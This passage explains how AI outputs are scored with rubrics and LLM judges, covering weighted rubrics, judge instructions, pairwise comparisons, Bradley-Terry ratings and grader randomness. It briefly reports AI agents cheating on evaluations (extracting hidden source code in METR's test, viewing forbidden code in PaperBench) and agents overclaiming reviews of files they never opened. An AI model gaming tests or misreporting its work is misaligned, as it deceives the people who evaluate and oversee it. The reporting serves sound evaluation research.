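A leaf's share of the total score is the product of its shares of the weight at each level. In the example, the main result has half the weight of its branch, and the branch has three quarters of the total, so the leaf is worth 37.5% of the score. In the real benchmark, the overall score is the unweighted average of the 20 papers' scores. The smallest rubric has 94 nodes, including branches, and the largest has 2,551, so a typical leaf in the smallest affects the overall score far more than a typical leaf in the largest.

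Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which drops the execution and result leaves and never runs the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on Code-Dev with the same agent setup. The scoring rule doesn't explain the whole difference, because the task was also easier when the agent didn't need working experiments. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.48, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). These are early results from old models, but the gap is a good reason to check which leaves a reported PaperBench score includes.

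### Is 0.8 twice as good as 0.4?

An answer that scores 0.8 has earned twice as many points as one that scores 0.4, but it is twice as good only if every point represents the same amount of quality and a score of zero means no quality. Rubrics rarely meet either condition.

Without the penalty, the fever rubric gives Reply A 0.8 and Reply B 0.5. If the paediatrician changed its points from 5, 3 and 2 to 4, 4 and 2, Reply A would still score 0.8, but Reply B would rise to 0.6. A's score would go from 1.6 times B's to 1.33 times B's, although the replies are the same and both sets of points seem reasonable.

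Zero isn't a natural starting point either. An empty reply to the haemophilia question would score −0.4, because it would incur the 10-point penalty for not directing the clinician to emergency help. The reply that mentioned fluids scored −0.12, but it makes no sense to ask how many times better it was than an empty one.

Points can also differ in how hard they are to earn. Starace and colleagues weighted PaperBench's rubric points by importance, not difficulty. When they let o1 work on a few papers for 36 hours, it earned most of its score in the first hour and improved little after that. People with training in machine learning started slowly but overtook it after about a day. Going from 40% to 80% on such a rubric may take much more ability than going from 0% to 40%.

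The size of an improvement also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, and an update raises that to 90%. Its average partial-credit score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If its successes on different criteria are independent, its chance of meeting all ten rises from $0.8^{10}$, about 11%, to $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. A developer could truthfully report that the score rose by an eighth, using partial credit, or that it more than tripled, using all-or-nothing scoring.

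### Counting the same fault twice

According to Chen and colleagues, one property of a rubric is that its criteria divide quality into mutually independent units. The haemophilia rubric lacks this property, because a reply that never mentions emergency help both misses the 10 points for mentioning it and incurs the 10-point penalty for omitting it. Adding an opening sentence that told the clinician to call for help would have raised the reply's score from −0.12 to 0.68 (17 out of 25), a gain of 80% of the available points.

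The physicians may well have wanted that, given what was at stake for the patient. Double counting is harder to defend when it is accidental. Suppose a second paediatrician adds a criterion to the fever rubric, "helps the parent prevent dehydration", worth 3 points. Reply A meets it with the same advice about drinks that already earned 5 points. Its score becomes 7 out of 13, or 0.54, and Reply B's becomes 5 out of 13, or 0.38. Reply A now scores higher despite its penalty, because the same advice earned points twice.

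A tree can limit this problem. If both criteria about drinks go into one branch with a fixed weight of 5, the branch is still worth 5 points no matter how many similar criteria someone adds later. In a flat list, every extra criterion increases the weight of its subject. A long list is therefore risky even if each item looks sensible, because a rubric writer can easily come up with eight criteria for good formatting but only one for whether the dose is correct.

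The leaves of a rubric tree can still overlap. In PaperBench, a submission without the script that runs its experiments fails every execution and result leaf, so it can lose most of its score over one missing file, however good the code is.

### Errors that should cancel everything else

Suppose Reply B's table had a misplaced decimal point and gave ten times the correct dose. Weighted scoring would subtract points for this error. HealthBench limits a penalty to 10 points, but the total of the positive points depends on how many criteria the physicians wrote, so the same dangerous advice lowers the score less when the rubric is longer. If the positive points total 25, a 10-point penalty lowers an otherwise perfect reply's score from 1 to 0.6. If they total 100, the score falls only to 0.9.

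A rubric can instead include a *gate*, a criterion that sets the whole score to zero if the answer fails it. That seems right for an answer that recommends a dangerous overdose, because clear explanations elsewhere don't make the overdose any safer. But a gate makes the score depend heavily on one verdict, and judges make mistakes. Those mistakes add up quickly under all-or-nothing scoring, where an answer must pass every checkpoint. If a judge is right about each checkpoint 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a flawless answer will pass all 20 checkpoints in only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of gradings. Under partial credit, the same answer would get 0.95 on average.

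Gates also hide progress among answers that fail. A developer whose system still makes one fatal error per reply can't tell from the score whether the rest of the reply has improved. It is probably better to report the partial-credit score and the share of replies with a fatal error separately than to look for a penalty that combines them in one number.

Testers must also decide how to score a run in which an AI system breaks the rules of the test. Starace and colleagues forbade agents to look at the original authors' code, found ten violations in 646 runs and gave the runs with violations a score of zero. With so few violations, the choice made little difference.

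The scoring of cheating attempts greatly affected the result when METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In some attempts the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

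METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The 95% confidence interval around the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, which excludes the other two estimates. This kind of interval accounts for the limited number of tasks and attempts, but not for the choice of how to score cheating. Counting cheats as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do.

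### Telling a judge never to give partial credit

So far the scoring rule has been a formula that a program applies after the judge finishes. People also put scoring rules in the judge's instructions, where their effects are harder to predict.

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested LLM graders on a university computer vision exam in which 570 students had written code for a total of 35 points. Two human graders had independently marked every student, and the target was the average of their marks. The researchers tried 171 combinations of model, instructions and settings. They normally gave the model the question, the rubric, a reference solution and the student's work.

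The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with neutral instructions, missed its target, the average of the two humans' scores, by a mean of 1.64 points. The two humans differed from each other by a mean of 2.61 points. Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the model. If one human gives a student 20 and the other 24, they are four points apart, but each is only two points from their average.

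They therefore compared the model with each human separately. With $M$ for the model's mark and $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the humans' marks, they calculated for every student

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|M - G_1| + |M - G_2|\right) - |G_1 - G_2|$$

A negative average means the model is closer to the human graders than they are to each other. Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.54, so it kept its advantage in the fairer test. Two other configurations, both using Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did better than a human grader. This is strong evidence that a judge with a rubric and a reference solution can mark code consistently. It doesn't show that the marks were correct, since the human graders could have made the same mistake as each other.

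The neutral instructions already told the judge to be strict but fair. Habibullah and colleagues then tested a harsher opening on 17 models with openly available parameters. It described the judge as a harsh teaching assistant, told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." For 14 of the models, the average error rose to 8 points or more, about three times the disagreement between the humans. Three models gave nearly every student zero.

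The researchers tested the sentences separately on three of the models. Calling the judge harsh changed the error by less than two points. The sentence banning partial credit made two of the three models give almost everyone zero, even without the sentence about minimum scores. The minimum-score sentence also made grading less accurate, and on the third model it led to a larger average error than the ban on partial credit did (15.55 points versus 12.92).

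The ban was a bad instruction because it contradicted the rubric, which awarded partial credit for each part of a question. It also depended on whether the student's code ran, which the judge could only guess because nobody ran the code during grading.

Some judges contradicted themselves. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations from two runs by hand and found that 20% and 43% of the submissions scored zero had explanations that listed partial credit. The judges may have followed the rubric when writing the explanation and the ban when giving the score. But removing the rubric's point breakdown from the instructions, which should have reduced the conflict, made the results worse in all five model families tested, and the researchers leave the cause open.

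Leading commercial models did better. Under the harsh instructions, the average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 3.54 to 5.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Both stayed below the 8-point limit, but GPT-5.5's error went from just below the humans' level of disagreement to well above it, and Claude Opus 5's was already above it.

On a second exam, in machine learning, the same harsh opening made ten of the 17 open models grade worse and seven grade better. Most of the models had marked that exam too generously under neutral instructions, and the harsh opening offset some of that. Someone who tested only one of the seven improved models, and only on this exam, might have concluded that harsh instructions improve grading.

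In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) compared stricter and more liberal instructions about partial credit on a discrete mathematics exam. The liberal version brought the AI marks closer to the human marks for all six model configurations. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in a student's total fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. Its totals were therefore more accurate on average but a worse guide to which students had done better. The study had only 28 submissions, and Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal version after finding the first version too harsh, so both changes need confirmation on another exam.

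Habibullah and colleagues advise never telling a judge to withhold credit. If a university has its own human-graded exams, they recommend training the judge on those instead of adjusting its instructions. After they trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams, the harsh openings raised the average error by at most 0.32 points.

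## Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

A grader comparing two programs only has to say which is better, not how many points a flawed one deserves. The education company No More Marking assesses pupils' writing this way. According to the company's own figures, reported by Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) in *The black box of AI assessment*, two human graders agree on the better of two pieces of creative writing about 85% of the time, and the company's AI judges agree with its human graders 82–83% of the time. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, describes comparisons as generally more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments.

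Comparing two answers can also reveal differences that are lost when each is scored separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different numbers. On 7,000 pairs of answers, it gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time. When it saw both answers together, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. Among the pairs with equal scores where the dataset's labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 chose that answer in 78.5% of the direct comparisons.

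A comparison shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. If two replies to the parent of the feverish child both recommend ten times the correct dose, one of them still wins, perhaps for its clearer layout. A developer could release five versions, each beating the last, without ever producing one that is safe to use. A single verdict also doesn't record how much better the winner was, so a narrow win counts the same as an overwhelming one.

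### Turning wins into strengths

Many verdicts together can recover some of that information. The usual method is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j))}$$

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance. Solving for the gap gives

$$s_i - s_j = \ln \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

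so a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Leaderboards often convert these strengths to the Elo scale from chess, where the same gap is about 70 points.

The model also predicts results between competitors that have never met. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the gaps in strength add up to 0.81, and A should beat C about 69% of the time. Given a full table of results, a program searches for the strengths that make the observed wins most probable.

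The predictions depend only on the gaps between strengths. Adding 100 to every strength doesn't change them, so a rating of 1,250 has no meaning without the other ratings on the same list. A system with a 60% win rate also gets the same rating whether it is slightly better on every question or much better on 60% of them and worse on the rest.

### One opponent or all of them

Win rates against a fixed baseline, as in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, are easy to produce, but equal differences in win rate don't mean equal differences in strength. Under the Bradley-Terry model, going from 50% to 55% takes a 0.20 increase in strength, while going from 90% to 95% takes 0.75. On a leaderboard with a weak baseline, the best systems are therefore crowded into the last few percentage points.

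The choice of baseline can also change how models rank. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to compare 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, with each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings.

Xu and colleagues then fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to the results of all possible pairings. Without any correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.814 to 0.854. Correcting for length while keeping the fixed baseline raised it to 0.950, and doing both raised it to 0.964. Comparing all the models with each other helps, but it doesn't remove length bias, which affects every comparison.

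Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of pairings by matching each new model with a few opponents of similar estimated strength. The number of opponents for each new model then grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the full tournament's did.

### AI verdicts and public votes

Chatbot Arena also publishes ratings on an Elo-like scale, but members of the public judge the answers, so a rating of 1,200 there doesn't measure the same thing as a 1,200 from an AI judge. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, Yi-34B-Chat ranked 8th of 20 with the AI judge but 17th in Arena's style-adjusted ranking from September 2024. Correcting the AI judge's verdicts for length moved the model down to 14th, closer to its Arena rank. The same correction moved Llama 3.1 405B from fifth to sixth, further from its Arena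 rank of second.

The questions differed as well as the voters, so the gap isn't purely a disagreement between people and a machine. But it shows why a correlation of 0.964 is less reassuring than it sounds. The 20 models ranged from Vicuna-13B to GPT-4o, and two rankings can agree on which models belong at the top and bottom but disagree about the order of closely ranked models, which is usually what a leaderboard's readers want to know.

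A public vote records only which answer a person preferred. A worried parent comparing two replies about a child's fever can say which was easier to follow, but probably not which gave the right dose.

### "The Coin Flip Judge?"

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan tested how AI judges handle two answers of nearly equal quality. The study used 29 questions in ten categories, from coding to ethics. Each question had two high-quality answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The judges were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, with the answers in random order, and also scored each answer on its own 50 times.

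The two models' answers received similar scores, averaging 9.3 out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 9.4 for GPT-4o. The mean gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. In pairwise comparisons, however, the most common verdict was a win for one answer on all 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and on 26 with GPT-4.1-mini.

Many of those verdicts were unsteady. The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. Each judge had a flip rate of zero on at least eight questions and above 20% on eight others. The highest was 56%, on a question where the judge's most common verdict was a tie.

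The result also depended on the set-up:

- The two judges had the same most common verdict on 22 of the 29 questions.
- Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases.
- Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.
- A single run matched the majority of the 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% took a majority vote over 11 runs.

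Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging amplifies quality differences that don't exist, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The statistical test behind the claim did not find that one model's answers scored higher overall across the 29 questions. But if each model gave the better answer to some of the questions, the differences would cancel out in that test. The repeated scores for an answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of only about 0.1 between two 50-run averages. The observed gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 suggest that the judges did have some preferences, and that scores crowded near 10 left little room to express them. Landesberg's result with GPT-5 also supports this.

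The study can't show whether those preferences matched quality, because no human graded the answers. One judge also graded answers from its own model. Both judges came from one provider, and there were few questions. Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality, so the flip rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary pairs. The findings still support treating a single pairwise verdict between two good answers as weak evidence. A single pair of scores is also weak evidence, since each score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

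### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single strength score, so it can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every match.

The reported rate of cycles depends heavily on what researchers count. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts any case where A beats B and B beats C but A fails to beat C, so a tie between A and C is enough. Xu and colleagues also counted violations involving ties, treating any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and then recounted without ties.

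Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and counted only full cycles. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. They separated full cycles from combinations with ties.

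| Study | What counts | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Violations, including ties | 4.0–8.5% of instructions |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Violations, no ties | 0.2–2.9% of instructions |
| Gupta and Kumar | Full cycles, judging coherence | 0.8–4.1% of triples |
| Brocai and Becker | Full cycles | 0.0% of triples |
| Brocai and Becker | A ties B, B ties C, but A and C don't tie | 3.6–29.3% of triples |

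The last row can occur without any mistakes. A kitchen scale that can't detect differences under five grams may show no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet correctly show that A is heavier than C.

Gupta and Kumar stress that low cycle rates can hide problems, because between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Some of this is expected, since eight summaries make 56 triples, and a cycle rate of 0.8% would put at least one cycle in about 36% of documents even if the cycles fell at random. The worst document for one judge is more worrying, because 30.4% of its triples formed cycles, compared with the 25% or so that random verdicts would produce.

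According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), earlier research found that such inconsistency is common, and worse in weaker judges. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they included ties, with GPT-3.5-Turbo inconsistent on 21–23% of instructions. But when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no full cycle among the 20 models.

Brocai and Becker explain that a judge can be inconsistent and still rank well because most of its reversals involve nearly equal items, where either verdict fits the Bradley-Terry model about equally well. When the order of the school text pairs changed, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of them and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across all the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on far-apart pairs strongly predicted ranking accuracy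 (0.90), while consistency on close pairs hardly did (0.25), though this rests on only 12 data points. The argument gives less reason to trust an inconsistent judge at the top of a leaderboard, where all the pairs are close.

A cycle can also arise without any error. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats most cycles as noise to filter out, but acknowledges that answers may excel on different dimensions, such as accuracy and creativity. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters. The first ranks the answers A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Any leaderboard that pools votes from people with different standards can produce this result.

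### Which format is easier to sway?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features change a judge's verdict. For each pair of answers from MT-Bench, they found the one the judge ranked lower and had another model rewrite it to sound more assertive, complex or flattering without changing its facts. Four openly available judges then graded the pairs again. The rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

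A second experiment makes it less likely that pointwise scores resist such changes only because they are too coarse to register differences between answers. Tripathi and colleagues wrote answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions, which a program could verify, and made the faulty answers more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same.

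When both answers followed all the instructions and differed only in style, the pointwise scores tied in 85–93% of cases. The pairwise verdicts tied in only 2–7%, although the judges could choose a tie and had been told to assess formatting alone.

Tripathi's result is compatible with Landesberg's finding that comparisons recovered real differences, because the two experiments gave judges different kinds of answers. Landesberg's tied scores often concealed a difference in quality, so asking for a winner helped. Tripathi's matched pairs had no such difference, and the judges chose on style instead. A tester who sees two equal scores doesn't know which situation applies. Tripathi's judges were also much weaker than GPT-5, and nobody has shown that newer judges are as easy to sway.

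### What allowing ties repairs

If a judge must name a winner, the results can't distinguish a slight preference from none. A tie option lets the judge report no difference, and the ranking can then count half a win for each side. This keeps the more assertive answer from winning repeatedly when the two are equally good.

Ties also change how much graders appear to agree. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support chatbots, compared three judges two at a time. Pairs of judges agreed on 66–76% of items when ties counted as a verdict, and on 82–91% of the items where neither judge declared a tie. The judges mostly agreed about which answer was better and disagreed about when a difference was too small to matter. The higher range leaves out the hardest items, so it should be reported with the lower one.

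A judge may not use a tie option when it has one, as Tripathi's matched pairs show. The option may not reduce inconsistency either. Xu and colleagues report that it made violations more frequent when the judge reasoned step by step, but their counts are mixed. Violations rose from 47 to 92 on one count and fell from 153 to 144 on another, which also treated near-even preferences as ties. Brocai and Becker's method runs both orders and records a tie when the verdicts conflict. It doesn't depend on the judge choosing a tie, but it requires twice as many judgments.

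A tie doesn't show how good the answers are. Two excellent answers get the same verdict as two dangerous ones unless the tester offers "both good" and "both bad" as separate verdicts.

### Choosing the format

A pointwise score is suited to checking whether an answer meets a standard, such as whether a reply is safe to send to a parent or a report contains the required facts. It works best when the criteria are explicit enough to check, as in Tripathi's formatting test. To judge preference or improvement, a comparison is a good fit. It can show whether a new version writes better stories than the old one, which is especially useful when both versions' stories would score 9 out of 10.

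The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons are better than scores for picking the best of several drafts. With two drafts, Landesberg found that pointwise scores achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick, while comparisons achieved 61.2%. Both figures were inflated by some deliberately bad answers in the sample. With four drafts and a strict limit on the amount of text the judge could process, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each draft once, because six comparisons reach the limit faster than four scores.

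For the fever question, a tester could first use a rubric to reject any reply with a wrong dose or a missing warning, then compare the replies that passed and choose the best one. If none passed, there would be no reply to send.

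## Stochastic graders: the same answer, different scores

A judge may give 7 out of 10 to Reply A, the short answer to the parent of the feverish child, and then give it 8 a minute later with the same instructions. Its choice between Reply A and Reply B can also change. Some of this variation is intentional, because developers build randomness into how a language model chooses words, but some remains when a tester turns that randomness off.

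### Chance in the choice of words

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting makes the pick more or less adventurous. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

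Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 7. At temperature 1 it will write 7 in about four runs out of ten. At temperature 0.5 the probability of a 7 falls to 31%. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the judge should write 8 every time.

Many judges write some reasoning before the score, and chance affects every token of that too. The judge may begin one run by praising Reply A for being brief, and another by noting that it names only two warning signs. Each opening makes different sentences likely to follow, so the probabilities of the possible scores may be quite different by the end of the reasoning.

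A tester can make the random choices repeatable by fixing the *seed*, the number from which the program generates them. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call the result "fixed randomness". The verdict then stays the same across runs, but another seed could have produced a different one. If a judge prefers Reply A in 60% of runs with different seeds, fixing the seed could make it return the less common verdict every time.

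In a preliminary test, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three judges pick the best of five answers 100 times per question at a temperature of 0.25, changing only the seed. Agreement among the judges ranged from 17% to 100% across runs. Half of the runs fell between about 40% and 47%, so the extremes exaggerate the problem, but someone who ran the test only once could have gotten the 100% run and reported perfect agreement.

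### Why temperature zero isn't enough

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, used GPT-4o Mini as a judge at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The judge's scores still varied over ten runs. OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical outputs under these settings.

The likely explanation starts with rounding. A computer that kept only three digits of every number would round 100 plus 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 would round to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last few, and running a language model takes an enormous number of additions.

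Providers process requests from several customers together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on what else the server is doing. This usually has no visible effect. If the probability of an 8 falls from 60% to 59.99%, the judge still writes 8. But if 7 and 8 are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one the judge writes. A near-tie between words early in the judge's reasoning can also change the score, because once one word differs, the rest of the text may differ too.

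Ayyagari mentions two other possible causes. Some models use a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model, and other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which parts. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari takes all of these explanations from earlier work and could not check them, because customers of a commercial service see only the outputs.

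### Four judges, ten runs each

Ayyagari measured how much judges' grades still vary at temperature zero. Ten AI models answered the questions in MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard once, and four judges then graded those answers ten times. On MT-Bench, the judges scored each answer from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, they compared each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. Each run on Arena-Hard included 5,000 comparisons. All the judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and Ayyagari works at Google.

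The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed. For MT-Bench, two runs disagree if they differ on which of two models scored higher on a question, or on whether the models tied.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
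| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

These averages combine many comparisons on which the judge's verdict never changed with a few on which it changed often. Gemini, the main judge in the study, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. Across all four judges, this rate was between 34% and 40%. So the judges differed mostly in how many comparisons received inconsistent verdicts, and much less in how often the runs disagreed on those comparisons.

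Haiku may look steadier than it is because a provider can store a verdict and return it when the same request comes in again, and Ayyagari did not disable this. The rates are therefore minimums, and stored answers could explain some of the gap between judges. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, which may have made it more or less steady than usual. In a pilot with that setting, about 24% of its outputs contained no readable verdict, apparently because it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem.

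Gemini's inconsistency hardly affected its overall ranking of the models. The models in its top one, top three and top five were the same in every run on both comparison benchmarks, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Ayyagari singles out one swap, between Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B on AlpacaEval 2. Their win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%, and they changed places in four of the ten runs.

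The other judges' rankings were less stable. On Arena-Hard, the set of models in Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. The set in Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, although Haiku changed its verdict on only about 19 of the 5,000 comparisons. Two models were almost tied for fifth place, so a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them.

Even Gemini's steady ranking did not reliably separate many neighbouring models. Ayyagari simulated 20,000 versions of each leaderboard by redrawing the questions at random and using one of the ten judge runs for each. A neighbouring pair counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the simulations. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four of nine on AlpacaEval 2. Across all judges, the number ranged from two to seven.

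Changing the judge made more difference than running Gemini again. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings one would expect to hold, such as a company's flagship model beating its budget model. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. A length limit had cut off roughly 13% of the answers on Arena-Hard. Judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers, which could have raised or lowered their disagreement on that benchmark.

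### Putting flip rates on the same scale

Ayyagari's percentages count disagreeing pairs of runs, so they need converting before anyone compares them with Yagubyan's flip rates, which count minority verdicts. If a judge has two possible verdicts and gives the less common one with probability $m$, two independent runs disagree with probability

$$2m(1-m)$$

With $m$ at 14%, this gives $2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86$, or about 24%. (With a small number of runs the observed share of disagreeing pairs is slightly higher, by a factor of $N/(N-1)$ for $N$ runs.)

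The formula works for one comparison, or for many with the same minority share, but not for an average over comparisons whose minority shares differ. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on 72% of comparisons and tosses a coin on the other 28%. Its average minority share is again 14%, but only 14% of its run pairs disagree. An average minority share of 14% can therefore correspond to anywhere between 14% and 24% of run pairs disagreeing.

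Ayyagari reports how Gemini's verdicts split in enough detail to estimate its flip rate in the other sense, which is roughly 3% on Arena-Hard. Yagubyan found a rate of 13.6%, but at a higher temperature and on pairs chosen to be close.

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found much less consistent judges. It ran three openly available models three times each, with random sampling on, and measured self-agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A common standard for good agreement is 0.8. When the judges assessed whether a summary was faithful to a news article, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.33, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.63 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.79. On MT-Bench conversations, where the judges chose between two chatbots or declared a tie, even Qwen3 scored only 0.56. It gave the same verdict in all three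 runs on 61.3% of the conversations.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) found nearly the opposite, that repeated judgments usually agreed. The researchers asked AI agents to review collections of files and recorded which files each agent opened. In 774 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the agent's report admitted the gap, didn't mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers repeated this judgment eight times for each run, and all eight verdicts agreed in 705 runs (91.1%). On average, a single verdict matched the most common one for that run 97.7% of the time.

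The judge in that study had an easier task than most because a program had already established which files the agent opened. The judge only had to compare the agent's claims with a list of those files, much as it would with a reference answer. In 43 of the 69 cases where its verdicts varied, the split was between a false claim and a silent omission. The choice between the two can depend on how one reads a sentence like "I evaluated the 210 issue packets".

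On the same scale, the overclaiming judge isn't much steadier than Gemini. Its flip rate is 2.3%, against about 3% for Gemini. It gave unanimous scores on 91.1% of items over eight runs, against Gemini's 87.5% over ten, though the two extra runs gave Gemini's scores more chances to differ. The judges in *Rating Roulette* were clearly less steady, perhaps because they were smaller and older and sampled their words at random. Nobody has run all these judges on the same task, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from what they were grading.

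### More questions or more runs?

A tester who can afford more gradings can run the judge again on the same questions or add new ones. To estimate an average score, adding new questions is usually the better use of the money.

Scores vary between items because some questions are harder than others and the system answers some better than others. They also vary within an item from one judge run to the next. If $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ is the standard deviation between items and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation between runs on the same item, the average over $n$ items with $k$ runs each has a standard error of

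$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nk}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between this average and the one the tester would get from an unlimited supply of similar questions. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while adding runs shrinks only the second.

Take scores between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between items and 0.10 within the judge. For 200 items and one run,

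$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{200} + \frac{0.01}{200}} = 0.0224$$

With ten runs, the second term becomes $0.01/2000$, and the standard error falls only to 0.0213 after 1,800 extra gradings. Grading 220 items once would achieve the same standard error with 20 extra gradings, and grading 2,000 items once would use the same 1,800 extra gradings but reduce the standard error to 0.0071. However, each new question needs a new answer and perhaps a new rubric, which can cost far more than another judge run.

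Extra runs help more when a tester compares two systems on the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so part of the variation between questions cancels out in the difference, while the judge's noise doesn't. Suppose the true difference between the two systems has a standard deviation of only 0.10 across questions, and each score has the same judge noise as before. With 200 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.0122 to 0.0077.

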